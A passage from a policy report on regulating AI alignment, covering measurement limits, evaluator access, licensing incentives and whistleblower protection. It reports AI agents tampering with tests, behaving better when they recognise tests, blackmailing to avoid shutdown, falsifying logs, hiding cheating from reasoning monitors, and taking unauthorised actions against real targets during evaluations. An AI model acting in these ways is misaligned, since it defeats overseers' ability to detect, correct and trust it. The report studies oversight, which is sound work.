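A legal limit would require more precise measurement than a ranking. Suppose a law caps tampering at 1 percent of runs, and an official runs an agent 100 times without seeing any. An agent that tampers in 2 percent of runs has about a 13 percent chance of getting the same result. To be 95 percent confident that the true rate is below 1 percent, the official needs 299 runs in a row without tampering, because an agent that tampers in 1 percent of runs has just under a 5 percent chance (0.99^299) of producing that many. A limit of 1 in 10,000 would require about 30,000 runs. That may be practical for tasks that take a minute, but not for tasks that take all day.

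The calculation also assumes that the agent behaves the same way in tests as in use. Suppose the coding agent still tampers in 4 percent of real runs, but recognises nine out of ten tests and never tampers in those. It will tamper in only 0.4 percent of test runs and pass easily. Running more tests would make the official more confident in the 0.4 percent figure without bringing it any closer to the real rate.

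Car regulators have already dealt with a product that behaved differently when tested. Volkswagen programmed millions of diesel cars to detect the official emissions test and control their emissions properly only during the test. On the road, some produced up to 40 times the permitted amount of nitrogen oxides. The EU later added tests on real roads, with instruments attached to the exhaust pipe.

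Officials could likewise measure how AI agents behave in ordinary use, but they would have more trouble than the car inspectors did. An instrument in the exhaust detects nitrogen oxides whatever the car's software does. An official studying an AI agent relies largely on records of its actions, and some of OpenAI's agents falsified theirs during the attack on Hugging Face. Volkswagen's engineers also wrote the deceptive code deliberately, so investigators could find it and prosecutors could charge people, but an AI model may learn to behave differently in tests without anyone intending it.

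### A good score on the wrong test

If a law rewards a good test score, developers have a reason to train their models on cases like the test. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) shows what can happen when they do. In earlier research that used fictional dilemmas, AI models from several companies sometimes did things like blackmail an engineer to avoid being shut down. The Anthropic team wanted to find out which kinds of training would stop this.

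The team first generated thousands of scenarios resembling the tests, kept about 10,000 transcripts in which the assistant behaved well, and trained Claude Sonnet 4 on them. The model's average rate of misbehavior, across tests of blackmail, research sabotage and framing someone for a crime, fell only from 22 to 15 percent. The team then used examples in which the assistant behaved well and was also more likely to reason about its values, and the rate fell to about 3 percent. With nearly three times as much of this data, it fell to about 1 percent.

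Training on cases like those tests almost eliminated the model's misbehavior in them, but it did not reduce misalignment in separate automated audits, which the team had not trained the model to pass. Kutasov and colleagues call such training risky because it makes misalignment harder to detect without reducing it much. Anthropic trained only two released models on these scenarios, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Haiku 4.5. Sonnet 4.5 almost never resorted to blackmail in the tests, but in situations far from its training it still misbehaved much more often than Claude Opus 4.5 did.

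Suppose a standard had required a rate below 1 percent on the blackmail test, and developers who met it had received a presumption of conformity. The easiest way to pass might have been to train on more cases like the test. That would have given the developer legal protection while removing one of the regulator's few ways of noticing the problem.

In the same experiments, the team also trained the model on conversations in which a user faces an ethical dilemma and the assistant gives thoughtful advice. Although these conversations looked nothing like the blackmail test, they improved the model's score on it as much as the test-like cases did, with one twenty-eighth of the data. The model also did better on a broader assessment of its behavior. So two versions of a model can get the same score even though one is better aligned, and an inspector who could read the training records would have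 some idea which one.

These were older models, and Anthropic chose both the tests and the audits. If a law adopted the audits as its new test, developers would have a reason to train on those too.

### A clean record and more cheating

A regulator could look for signs of cheating in what a model writes instead of using test scores. Many models write out their reasoning before they act, and some write that they are about to take a shortcut. A standard might therefore require that a developer's monitors find few such statements.

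Google has evidence of how that could go wrong. Its safety report on Gemini 4 Argon, in a passage that Cheng quotes, describes a small training run, not part of any product, in which the company accidentally applied a shortcut penalty to the model's written reasoning. During training, words related to cheating became 61 percent less frequent in the reasoning, while features of the model's solutions that suggest cheating became 26 percent more common. The share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2 percent to 36.4 percent. If the total number of shortcuts also grew by 26 percent, the number of unmentioned ones roughly quadrupled.

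Google compared this with a similar run in which the penalty did not apply to the reasoning. In that run, the model mentioned cheating about as often at the end as at the start, which suggests that the penalty caused the model to stop mentioning it in the first run. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) gives the episode as an example of why Google does not penalise what a model writes in its reasoning.

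A standard that counted admissions of cheating would have recorded a large improvement in this model while it was getting worse. If fines depended on that count, developers would have a reason to do deliberately what Google did by accident. They would not need to intend any deception, since a team told to reduce flagged transcripts could easily choose this penalty as the quickest way. This was one small run, and the effect might be weaker or stronger in a leading model, but it is still a good reason not to punish a company for what its model admits.

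A clean record may also be losing value for reasons unrelated to such penalties. Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues at the UK AI Security Institute, which tests leading models before release, call an AI agent monitorable to the extent that someone can catch it doing something undesirable. Their paper, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (2026), found that many of the properties that make this possible are weakening, some faster than the team had expected. A standard that relied on reading models' reasoning could therefore become less useful each year, even if every developer followed it honestly.

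### Rules that do not need a measure of alignment

Regulators oversee aircraft and oil platforms without a single number for safety, so the lack of one for alignment need not rule out standards. A **process standard** could target the particular practices that make misalignment harder to find. The two experiments suggest some candidates. Developers could have to:

- keep penalties for cheating away from written reasoning, and check their training systems for accidental ones;
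- hold back some alignment tests from training, and report those results separately;
- record which training data resembles the tests they publish.

An inspector could check all of this without deciding whether the model was aligned. The first rule prescribes a training method, which is a drawback according to the visibility argument, but it is narrow, and at least one leading developer already follows it. These rules would work only if inspectors had access to training records, since a company's own summary might omit an error its staff had missed. The rules would also need continuing evidence that each practice matters. For example, protecting a model's written reasoning achieves little once the model can do the same work without writing anything down.

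Winter (2026) argues in *Suspicious Minds* that AI must not become less scrutable as it becomes more capable. A standard could apply this principle by testing how well a developer can catch misbehavior. Testers would instruct a model to break a rule secretly and count how often the developer's monitors detected it. This is easier to score than alignment because the testers know which runs contain the violation. The test would show whether the developer was likely to catch a misaligned model, but not whether a given model was misaligned.

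Instead of reporting a score, a developer can make a **safety case**, which is a structured argument, with evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. Britain made safety cases compulsory for offshore oil and gas installations after an explosion on the Piper Alpha platform killed 167 people in 1988. The operator has to explain why its own platform is safe, and the regulator can reject the explanation.

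The coding agent's developer might claim that the agent tampers in fewer than 1 percent of customers' runs. The developer would support this with test results, but would also have to argue that the agent behaves the same way in tests as in use. It might support that argument with a sample of real runs that engineers had checked by hand. A reviewer could then challenge the weakest step, perhaps by asking whether the engineers had relied on the agent's own account. Some company documents already have parts of this structure. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) includes an assessment of cheating and overreach, and sets out key assumptions in its assessment of loss of control.

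The reliability of a safety case depends on the people who challenge it. In 2006, a Royal Air Force Nimrod caught fire over Afghanistan, killing all 14 people on board. Charles Haddon-Cave, who led the official review, found in 2009 that the people who prepared the aircraft's safety case had assumed it was safe because it had flown for decades, and had left more than 40 percent of the hazards they listed unresolved. An AI safety case would need a reviewer who understood the model well enough to find such gaps and had the authority to stop a release. The developer would also have to revise the case whenever customers started using the model in a new way.

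Frequent revision could keep any of these rules from becoming outdated. The US Food and Drug Administration lets makers of AI medical devices describe future changes in advance, in a Predetermined Change Control Plan. This approach suits the narrow devices it mostly approves, whose performance reviewers can still assess. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* notes that the agency had authorised no devices that used generative AI by early 2025. A frontier developer would find it much harder to predict what its next update would change.

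A revised standard would also have to apply to models already on the market. Gemini 3.1 Pro turned out to be unusually good at controlling what its written reasoning reveals, but Cheng notes that nobody knew this when Google released the model, because the test for that ability did not exist yet. The finding would have had no consequences under a standard that checked models only at release.

Bengio and colleagues describe an "evidence dilemma," in which acting too early can entrench measures that don't work, while waiting for proof can leave people exposed to serious harm. Legislators could reduce the risk of entrenchment by giving each standard's legal protection an expiry date. If a presumption of conformity lapsed after a year unless the drafters renewed it, no company could rely on an outdated test for long. The drafters would need permanent staff, because a volunteer committee that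 takes three years to write a standard can't reconsider it every year. Companies would also have less reason to follow the standard, because doing so would give them less certainty.

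## Can independent evaluators supply what lawmakers and companies lack?

A safety case needs a reviewer who understands the model and doesn't work for its developer. The obvious candidates are independent evaluators, outside organisations that test AI models or examine how a company builds them. They have technical knowledge that lawmakers lack and are more credible than a company reporting on itself, but nearly all of them need the company's permission to evaluate its models or practices.

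### Who evaluates frontier models now?

Four organisations do much of the best-known outside testing:

| | What it is | What it mainly looks for | Basis for its access |
|---|---|---|---|
| **METR** | American nonprofit | How much AI agents can do alone, and whether developers could lose control of them | Agreement with each developer |
| **Apollo Research** | Research organisation in London | Whether models deceive or scheme against the people using them | Agreement with each developer |
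| **UK AI Security Institute** | Government body | Dangerous abilities, weak safeguards, loss of control | Agreement with each developer |
| **CAISI** | Office in the US Commerce Department | National security risks | Agreement with each developer |

METR often gets access to a model a few weeks before release. When it tested GPT-5 in 2025, it could read the model's written reasoning, and OpenAI answered a list of questions about how the model was trained. In return, OpenAI's lawyers and communications staff had to approve METR's report before publication. METR says it takes no payment from developers for evaluations, though it has accepted free use of their models.

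In May 2025, Apollo found that an early version of Claude Opus 4 deceived people so readily that Apollo advised Anthropic not to release it, even for use inside the company. Anthropic published this advice and released a later version, saying it had largely fixed the problem. Anthropic supplied the evidence for the fix. Apollo influenced the release decision but had no authority over it.

*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) points out that the UK institute works by agreement with developers and has no statutory right to test. Its agreements do allow tests that no customer could run. In *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren’t happy*, Nolan (2026) reports that for cybersecurity tests in July the institute turned off key filters that normally block dangerous requests and gave the models internet access. Mythos 5 then took 17 unauthorised actions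 against real people and organisations, and GPT-5.6 Sol took two. The models invented identities on GitHub, a site where programmers share code, and sent deceptive emails. The institute's researchers still don't fully understand why the models turned from the test environment to real targets.

Since 2024, OpenAI and Anthropic have let CAISI test their models before release, according to the James Madison Institute, a free-market think tank. Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI signed similar agreements on 5 May 2026 that also allow tests in classified settings (AI Law Wiki, *News CAISI Google Microsoft xAI May 2026*, 2026).

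A developer can deny any of these four access to its next model, or give them less time with it. The European Commission is the exception, because it has had a legal right to demand access since August. An evaluator without that right has a reason to avoid annoying the developer, even if nobody threatens it. The developer can also choose what an evaluator examines, as OpenAI did when it invited METR to examine the agents that attacked Hugging Face but not its own safeguards. Government institutes also depend on ministers, who can redirect or close them.

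### From queries to staff

Stephen Casper and colleagues argued in *Black-Box Access Is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (2024) that evaluators who can only send a model questions and read its answers will miss important faults. Deeper access would let them draw stronger conclusions about the coding agent described earlier, which sometimes edits its tests:

| Access | What an evaluator can do | What it can learn about the agent |
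|---|---|---|
| **Queries to the released model** | Set tasks and count failures | That it cheats, if it cheats during the test |
| **Early access with filters off and reasoning visible** | Test before launch and read what the model writes as it works | Whether it plans to cheat or mentions that it is in a test |
| **Weights** | Alter the model's internal workings or retrain a copy | Whether it cheats more when it can't recognise a test |
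| **Training records and logs of real use** | Check the rewards, search for leaked test questions, count real cases | Why it cheats, and how often it does so at work |
| **Staff** | Ask what people knew and who decided | Whether the company understood the problem and followed its own policy |

Suppose again that the agent cheats in 4 percent of real runs but recognises most tests, so an evaluator who can only query it measures 0.4 percent. An evaluator who also has the weights can look for the internal pattern that appears when the agent recognises a test, suppress it, and run the test again. Anthropic did this with Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 2025, and the model misbehaved somewhat more often. An evaluator with logs of real use can count the edits directly, without an artificial test.

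For alignment, logs and training records may therefore be more useful to evaluators than weights. But a company can more easily hand them over selectively, and an agent may have falsified them, as some of OpenAI's agents did. An evaluator who can interview staff might learn that some logs are missing.

Deeper access also creates risks. A thief could steal weights from an evaluator with poor security, and shared logs could expose customers' private work. If evaluators work on the developer's premises, the weights are safer, but the developer can watch what they examine. Industry critics quoted in the Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* object that compulsory audits could expose trade secrets. That risk is a good reason for secure rooms and confidentiality rules, but a weak reason to keep evaluators out, since companies already show their finances to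 accountants who also work for competitors.

For independent evaluators, time can matter as much as access to a model. In early 2026 Apollo began testing Claude Opus 4.6, but doubted the results would reveal much about the model's alignment because its outputs so often mentioned that it was being tested. Designing better experiments would have taken too long, so Apollo gave no formal assessment, and Anthropic released the model without one.

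### A voluntary review with export controls behind it

On 2 June 2026 President Trump signed an executive order that set up a federal review of new models before release. The Federal Register's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026) gives the procedure:

1. Officials develop a classified test of models' hacking abilities, and the director of the National Security Agency (NSA) decides which models count as "covered frontier models."
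2. A developer may ask whether a model it is working on counts.
3. If it does, the developer may give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners.
4. The developer and the government together choose the partners that get early access.

The order states that it doesn't authorise any mandatory license. Its benchmark measures only a model's ability to carry out cyberattacks. Officials with a model for 30 days might notice that it deceives its users, but the order doesn't require them to check for this. It wouldn't cover the cheating coding agent unless the agent were also highly capable at cyberattacks.

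The White House finalised the framework in August but had not published it by 10 September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026), or by 13 October, according to Conner (2026) in *The Many Open Questions*. Nolan's sources said that it covers closed models that are "state-of-the-art" and pose a national security risk, but doesn't clearly define either term, and that it appears to leave out models with downloadable weights. Officials have the least control over those models after release.

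Under the framework, developers are reportedly asked to submit models that are as close to launch-ready as possible. By then, a developer has finished most of the training, may have used the model internally for months, and would lose the most by starting again. During the review, the developer's employees would reportedly have limited access to the model. That would be a rare federal restriction on internal deployment, but it would begin late in the model's internal use.

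BBB National Programs, a nonprofit that runs self-regulation programs for American industries, argues that such a review is neither accountability nor self-regulation. Its *Voluntary Review Is Not the Same Thing as AI Accountability* (2026) describes review as government and industry exchanging information and identifying risks. Accountability usually also needs standards, transparency, independent evaluation and a way to compare a company's conduct with its promises. Independent self-regulation needs much the same, from a body that the industry sets up but doesn't control. The organisation would gain if AI companies adopted its kind of program, but the distinction is sound, because a developer could complete the federal review without the public learning which tests it took or how it did.

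Events soon after the order suggest that a company could still suffer for refusing the review. On 12 June the Commerce Department applied export controls to Anthropic's Fable and Mythos models, which removed them from public access. Two weeks later OpenAI limited the launch of GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners at the government's request, and waited until July for approval of a wider release. The Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (2026) calls the program "voluntary" in name only. The Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion from the political right.

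The federal government has shown that it can stop a release within days, which no evaluator or state regulator has done, but it lacks a public standard. Anthropic disputed that the technique officials had flagged was dangerous, said rival models could do the same, and complained that it had seen almost none of the evidence. Outsiders had no neutral body to consult about the dispute. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) calls for verifiable evidence in place of "institutional faith," and that applies to the government's verdicts as well as the companies' claims.

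### Licensing the evaluators

Gillian Hadfield, a professor at Johns Hopkins University, and Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, proposed a way to give private evaluators legal force in *Regulatory Markets* (2023). It would work in five steps:

1. The government sets the results it wants, such as a maximum accident rate, and leaves the methods open.
2. It licenses private regulators that can show they are able to achieve those results.
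3. Each developer must buy oversight from one of them, and may choose which.
4. The private regulators write detailed rules, check their clients, and compete to find cheaper and better methods.
5. The government checks the regulators and withdraws the license of any that let its clients miss the target.

Officials would then need to know much less about AI than if they wrote the rules themselves. But the first step requires a measurable result, and nobody has a measure of alignment comparable to an accident rate.

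California's SB 813, introduced in 2025, was the first bill to apply the idea to AI, according to policy researcher Anton Leicht's essay *Don’t Outsource AI Governance Just Yet* in The Dispatch. The state's attorney general would license "multistakeholder regulatory organizations," and developers that met such an organization's standards would be shielded from tort claims over harm from their models. A legislative committee held the bill that year.

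Leicht points out that the shield is attractive only while liability is unpredictable. If courts or legislators clarified what a careful developer owes, such developers would have little reason to join, so the scheme gives its supporters a reason to leave liability law unclear. He also doubts that the threat of lawsuits restrains people who expect their next model to transform the world. SB 813 also would not have given anyone the power to stop a reckless release.

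The federal draft of June 2026, the Great American AI Act, would address two of these complaints by making evaluation compulsory and adding a way to block a release. Private evaluators, called independent verification organizations, would check whether a large developer obeys the law and has an adequate safety framework, as DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026) explains. The risks they would assess include loss of control, according to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Trahan Obernolte AI Framework FAQ* (2026).

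| | Regulatory markets (2023) | SB 813 (2025) | Federal draft (June 2026) |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Who licenses** | The government | California's attorney general | CAISI |
| **Must developers take part?** | Yes | No | Yes, if large |
| **Who pays the evaluator** | The developer | Presumably the developer | Presumably the developer, which must retain one |
| **What the developer gains** | Permission to operate | Protection from tort claims | No protection of its own |
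| **After a failed check** | Penalties from the private regulator | Presumably no shield | Referral to an attorney general, who can ask a court to block deployment |

Under the federal draft, evaluators would monitor developers continuously and report to CAISI at least twice a year. They could lose their licenses for a serious lack of independence or for using obsolete methods, according to the summary from Representative Jay Obernolte's office. The summary gives them "sufficient access to company materials" but doesn't specify whether this includes weights, training records or interviews, so what they could examine would depend heavily on who decides what is sufficient. The Washington Examiner's *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House* reported that the FRONTIER Act also requires independent audits. Outside audits were already the main difference between Illinois's law and those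 of California and New York, according to IAPP's *A view from DC*.

In the Washington Examiner's *The uncomfortable truth behind AI debate* (2026), Hadfield argues against simply paying CAISI to run the tests, because good tests don't exist yet and a paying market would attract the money and talent to invent them. This is a reasonable argument for funding evaluators, but a weaker one for giving their verdicts much legal weight straight away, because the first licensed evaluators would be using methods that even supporters of the licensing system consider unfinished.

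### When a developer picks its own judge

In all these plans, the developer appears to choose its own evaluator, which gives the developer a reason to pick a lenient one and evaluators a reason to become lenient.

Credit-rating agencies are the standard cautionary example for independent evaluators. Before the 2008 financial crisis, banks that turned mortgages into securities paid the agencies to rate those securities, and could switch to another agency. In 2006, Moody's gave its top rating to about 30 mortgage-related securities every working day. Eighty-three percent of the mortgage securities that received the top rating that year were later downgraded, according to the US Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission (2011).

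An older episode suggests that the payments influenced the agencies' ratings, although bad predictions of house prices could also explain their errors. Moody's began charging the issuers of corporate bonds in 1970, while Standard & Poor's charged investors until 1974. John Jiang, Mary Harris Stanford and Yuan Xie compared the two agencies' ratings of the same bonds in *Does It Matter Who Pays for Bond Ratings?* (2012). Moody's ratings were higher on average until Standard & Poor's also started charging issuers, and then the gap closed because Standard & Poor's raised its ratings.

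Suppose, with invented numbers, that a developer pays its evaluator $5 million a year and replaces it half the time after an unfavorable report. An honest unfavorable report costs the evaluator $2.5 million on average. A false pass costs it a license worth $20 million if someone finds out, so honesty is more profitable only if the chance of discovery is above 12.5 percent. If officials recheck one in five evaluations and each recheck has a 50 percent chance of catching a false pass, the chance of discovery is 10 percent, and the evaluator earns more by being lenient. If officials, rather than the developer, choose the evaluator, an unfavorable report costs it nothing, and even a small chance of discovery makes honesty more profitable.

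### The Gujarat experiment

Economists have tried this remedy on pollution auditors. The Indian state of Gujarat required factories with high pollution potential to commission a yearly environmental audit, and each factory chose and paid its auditor. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013) describes a two-year experiment that Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone, Rohini Pande and Nicholas Ryan ran with the state's pollution regulator. They randomly assigned 233 of 473 factories to new rules and left the rest under the old ones.

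The new rules changed four things:

- The researchers assigned each factory an auditor at random.
- Auditors received a fixed fee from a central fund.
- A second team returned to a random sample of factories to repeat the measurements.
- In the second year, auditors earned more if their readings matched the second team's.

Under the old rules, auditors reported that 7 percent of factories exceeded the limit for particulates, the fine dust in smoke. The second measurements put the true figure at 59 percent. Many of the auditors' readings were just below the legal limit, which suggests the auditors invented them. Under the new rules, auditors were 80 percent less likely to falsely pass a factory. Auditors who worked under both sets of rules in the same period reported more honestly under the new ones, so the improvement didn't come from choosing more honest auditors.

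The factories under the new rules also cut their pollution, by 0.21 standard deviations on average, and the dirtiest ones cut it most. The experiment can't show how much of this effect would have come from random assignment alone, since the fee and the repeat visits changed at the same time.

The lesson about payment should carry over to AI, because it depends on how much evaluators earn and who pays them, not on what they measure. Applying it would also cost little. The federal draft already lets CAISI collect fees from large developers, so Congress could have CAISI assign the evaluators and pay them out of those fees. The precedent in finance is discouraging. In 2010 the US Senate voted 64 to 35 to have a board assign rating agencies to complex securities, but the final law replaced this with a study, and regulators never adopted the idea.

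Repeat measurements will be harder to use for AI than for smoke. A second team with the same instrument can show that a smoke reading was false, but if two teams both give a coding agent tests that it recognises as tests, they will agree and both be wrong. Officials would do better to recheck with a different kind of access, for example by comparing one team's test results with another team's count of the same behaviour in logs of real use.

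Gujarat also had hundreds of factories to share among its auditors, while AI has perhaps a dozen frontier developers and a few organisations able to evaluate them. A developer could therefore guess which evaluator it would be assigned, but the assignment would still stop it from firing that evaluator.

The Gujarat regulator could also close a factory or cut off its water and electricity, so an accurate reading put a heavy polluter at risk. An accurate report on an AI model has no such consequence unless somebody can act on it.

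In a related experiment, reported in *The Value of Regulatory Discretion* (2018), the same economists and regulator doubled the rate of inspections at some factories and assigned the extra visits at random. The factories complied only slightly more. The regulator's own inspectors had been better at choosing which factories to visit because they already knew which were the worst offenders. For AI, this suggests that officials should assign evaluators at random but let them follow their suspicions once inside.

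### Where would the evaluators come from?

Hadfield writes in the Washington Examiner that the few organisations doing the strongest independent work, such as METR, Apollo and Transluce, are small and depend on the access they can negotiate. If each of a dozen developers needed a permanent team of ten, evaluators would need 120 people, more than three times the number who evaluate models at the EU's AI Office. A legal requirement for independent evaluation would create jobs for evaluators, but developers want to hire the same people and can usually pay more.

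Many evaluators will therefore have worked for a developer or will hope to work for one. METR's founder, Beth Barnes, used to work at OpenAI. Experience at a developer helps an evaluator know where to look, but an evaluator who wants a job at a company may hesitate to embarrass it.

Research on credit analysts supports both views. *Revolving Doors on Wall Street* (Jess Cornaggia, Kimberly Cornaggia and Han Xia, 2016) found that analysts inflated the ratings of their future employers. *The Job Rating Game* (Elisabeth Kempf, 2020) found that investment banks tended to hire the more accurate analysts from Moody's, which gives analysts a reason to do good work. A narrow rule would keep some of this benefit by letting evaluators join the industry, but not a company they had recently judged. They would also have to sell any shares left over from an earlier job. Because there are so few frontier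 developers, even this rule would close off a large part of an evaluator's career, so salaries would have to be higher to compensate.

Evaluators can also cause the accidents they are meant to prevent. In August 2026 it emerged that Irregular, an outside testing company, had misconfigured a security test, allowing Meta's Muse Spark 1.1 to reach the internet. The model then broke into another company's service and made unauthorised changes, according to Nolan. More evaluators running more dangerous tests would create more chances for such mistakes.

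The federal draft would make evaluators immune from claims for losses caused by a model they had audited. Some protection is probably necessary, because a small nonprofit can't insure itself against a catastrophe at a company worth hundreds of billions. But immunity removes one of the few penalties for a careless audit, so the threat of losing a license would have to be the main deterrent. Congress could keep the immunity for honest misjudgments and withdraw it for gross negligence.

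### Checks that only an outsider can vouch for

An evaluator's findings apply to the version it tested, and the developer may change the model afterward. Apollo's findings on Claude Opus 4, for instance, concerned a version that customers never used. In principle, technical proofs could show that the model in use is the one that passed.

*Beyond Training*, the September 2026 study of inference-time governance, which means governing models while they run, rates three such proofs among its 20 mechanisms:

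- a sealed part of a computer chip that produces a signed statement of which model it is running;
- a mathematical proof that a particular model produced an answer, which doesn't reveal the weights;
- a certificate from the hardware itself for each piece of work.

Pure self-regulation blocks these three because each needs a trusted outsider, which companies that write their own standards can't supply. Under self-regulation, one of the other 17, monitoring models' written reasoning, becomes a central tool because companies can agree to reveal that reasoning without a law. Another 12 are useful in support, and the remaining four have no role.

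Self-regulation blocks three mechanisms, but the practical loss is limited because only one of them, the sealed chip, is close to ready. The hardware exists, but developers don't yet give customers the chip's statements along with the model's answers. The other two mechanisms need years of research, and the study rates them as irrelevant under national law too, for now. The sealed chip would play only a supporting part under national law. It becomes a central tool when several governments agree on a shared authority to verify its statements, since a rival country has little reason to accept a certificate from a developer's own government.

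The result also depends on the study's definition of self-regulation, which excludes any arrangement with an independent certifier. The ratings are one researcher's judgment, and a second person who rated seven of the 20 mechanisms for technical readiness agreed on five. So the study doesn't prove that verification requires legislation. An industry could create a certifier by contract, give it a fixed income and let it publish without permission. But a developer that disliked the findings could still leave when the contract ended.

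## What can employees, outside researchers and the public oversee?

Distributed oversight means scrutiny by many people and groups, including employees, journalists and customers, with no central regulator. Employees already work with a developer's unreleased models, and anyone can try a model once it goes on sale. Professional evaluators need a contract or a law before they can examine unreleased models.

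One argument for having many people oversee AI is that together they are more likely to notice a fault. If each of 100 people independently has a 2 percent chance of noticing it, there is an 87 percent chance that at least one of them will (1 − 0.98^100). This calculation doesn't hold if all 100 rely on the same company summary, because they will miss the same things, or if the fault is in a model that none of them can use.

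### Oversight without a center

Political scientists call governance polycentric when several partly independent bodies, each with its own powers, share control of an activity and watch one another. Elinor Ostrom, a Nobel laureate in economics, studied communities that managed fisheries, forests and irrigation in this way. In Alanya, Turkey, fishers drew lots for fishing spots and moved along one spot each day, so everyone got a turn at the good ones. They hardly needed inspectors, because anyone who found someone else in their spot for the day knew who had cheated. Ostrom found that lasting arrangements usually had monitors who belonged to the community or answered to it, and penalties that rose with repeated offences.

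AI developers are much harder to watch than boats. *Who Can Say No?*, which applies the theory to AI, argues that no organisation controls the whole chain from computer chips to a model's use, but that each kind of actor can do something without waiting for the others:

| Who | What they can do alone |
|---|---|
| **Frontier developers** | Publish who can stop a model, and how long each one took to build and to check |
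| **Other developers** | Keep and publish similar records for every release |
| **Governments and militaries** | Refuse to buy from suppliers that cannot say who checks and stops their systems |
| **Investors** | Put the same questions to companies they own, publish who answered, and vote accordingly |
| **Companies that use AI** | Name a person who can overrule the system, and count how often that happens |

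None of them can slow a rival, and no country can slow another. Three of the paper's four authors disclose that they work on tools for reviewing decisions, so they have an interest in one of the remedies they propose. The paper is still right in its main point that an outsider at most laboratories can ask, warn or publish but cannot stop anything.

The table has no row for employees, researchers or the public because they mostly supply information that others act on. An employee's warning has leverage if a customer cancels a contract or a prosecutor opens a case in response. Customers' power is also limited. *Final Authority in AI Governance* (Wang, 2026) argues that the organisation using an AI agent should decide what the agent may do within it. A bank could use that authority to block an agent's payment, but it could not change the training reward that taught the agent to cheat.

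### What can staff report, and to whom?

Employees have the best view of alignment, since they can see unreleased models, training rewards and the arguments about both. For years some could not safely talk about what they saw. OpenAI used to threaten departing staff with the loss of shares they had already earned unless they promised never to criticise the company. The researcher Daniel Kokotajlo refused to sign. In May 2024 the journalist Kelsey Piper described the agreements in Vox, and within a week OpenAI said it would not enforce them. Changing the contracts did not change the company's models, but it meant that later critics risked less by speaking out.

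California's SB 53 gives employees two levels of protection. A company may not retaliate against any employee who reports a violation of the law, such as a false statement about safety. Only "covered employees," who are responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents, are also protected when they report a danger that breaks no law. LawAI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* notes that this definition might cover a large share of a company's staff or only its safety team, and that a court may have to decide. The danger must also meet the law's definition of catastrophic risk, so a threat to 49 people is too small. New York's general whistleblower law covers significant harm to even one person.

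The cheating coding agent described earlier would not qualify as a catastrophic danger. An engineer who reported it would be protected only if the company had broken a rule, for example by shipping the agent when it exceeded the company's published limit of 1 percent. Vague frameworks therefore reduce what employees can report with protection, as well as what courts can enforce.

The internal reporting procedure is stronger. Under the statute's text in Counsel Stack's *California § 1107.1* (2025), a large developer must let covered employees report anonymously, update them every month on its investigation, and show the reports to its officers and directors every quarter, leaving out any director a report accuses. If an employee sues and shows that reporting contributed to their dismissal, the company must prove by "clear and convincing evidence" that it would have dismissed them anyway.

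LawAI finds larger gaps outside the company:

- The law does not protect contractors or outside evaluators, although developers often rely on them for safety tests.
- The state can fine a company only $10,000 for retaliating, though the employee can also sue for damages.
- The attorney general has no clear mandate to intervene if the company has broken no law, and the emergency office that receives incident reports has no clear power to make a company change anything.

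An engineer could follow every step correctly and find that nobody had the authority to act. The omission of evaluators will matter more soon. LaCasse reports in *Autonomous cyberattacks fuel US Congress' AI focus through 2026 midterms and beyond* that a California law signed in September 2026 requires the state to designate independent verification organizations by 2028.

Europe's reporting channel is open to more people, including contractors, shareholders and managers as well as employees, according to Pingen (2026), in *Commission Launches AI Act Whistleblower Tool*. The European Commission's *AI Act Whistleblower Tool* explains that they can stay anonymous and receive follow-up questions from officials through a secure inbox. The channel opened in November 2025, but legal protection for its users began only in August 2026, Digital Watch's *EU unveils AI whistleblower tool* reported.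 The AI Office can use its investigative powers to follow up a report. However, SB 53 protects covered employees who report a danger to certain recipients, and these do not include the AI Office or the press. An engineer in San Francisco who reported a danger to the AI Office might have to rely on untested arguments under California's other employment laws.

Senator Chuck Grassley's AI Whistleblower Protection Act would let employees take warnings to Congress, the Justice Department or a superior. If a company retaliated, the employee could get their job back and twice the lost pay. As of June 2026, Legisletter's *AI Whistleblower Protection Act* (2025) showed no progress on the bill since its referral to a committee in May 2025. Twenty-two groups have backed it, according to the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Support Grows for AI Whistleblower Protection Act*.

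Whistleblowers also need a federal official who can act on what they report. Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026) reported in *The strongest AI bills yet* on 4 December that three broader bills would create one. Each would set up a regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models.

### A resignation reaches the Senate

Some employees go to the public instead. Jacob Coxon, who had helped train models at OpenAI and Anthropic, resigned from Anthropic in September 2026 and accused the laboratories of "gambling with our lives." Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's work on stress-testing alignment, stayed at the company but put the risk that AI kills everyone within a decade above 10 percent and said that Anthropic did not yet have a plan for aligning superintelligence.

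People with knowledge of talks between Senators Amy Klobuchar, Ted Cruz and John Thune said Coxon's resignation was a large part of the motive for a bipartisan safety bill. Gold (2026) reported in *Bipartisan AI safety bill gains momentum on the Hill* that the senators might introduce it within a week. Less than three weeks later, on 29 September, Everett and Gold (2026) reported in *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate* that the talks had stalled.

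Resigning attracts attention partly because the person gives something up, but it can be done only once, and someone who has left can't see the next model. Coxon can speak more freely about what was wrong in September, but that information will soon be out of date, whereas Hubinger can still see what Anthropic is training.

### Researchers outside the companies

Most outside researchers study models that anyone can use. When they find a fault, they usually tell the developer privately, allow time for a repair, and then publish. In 2023, for example, Milad Nasr, Nicholas Carlini and colleagues found that ChatGPT, when asked to repeat one word forever, eventually output pieces of its training data, including people's contact details. They told OpenAI in August and published 90 days later, in November. A deadline like this gives a company a reason to act even though the researchers cannot order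 it to.

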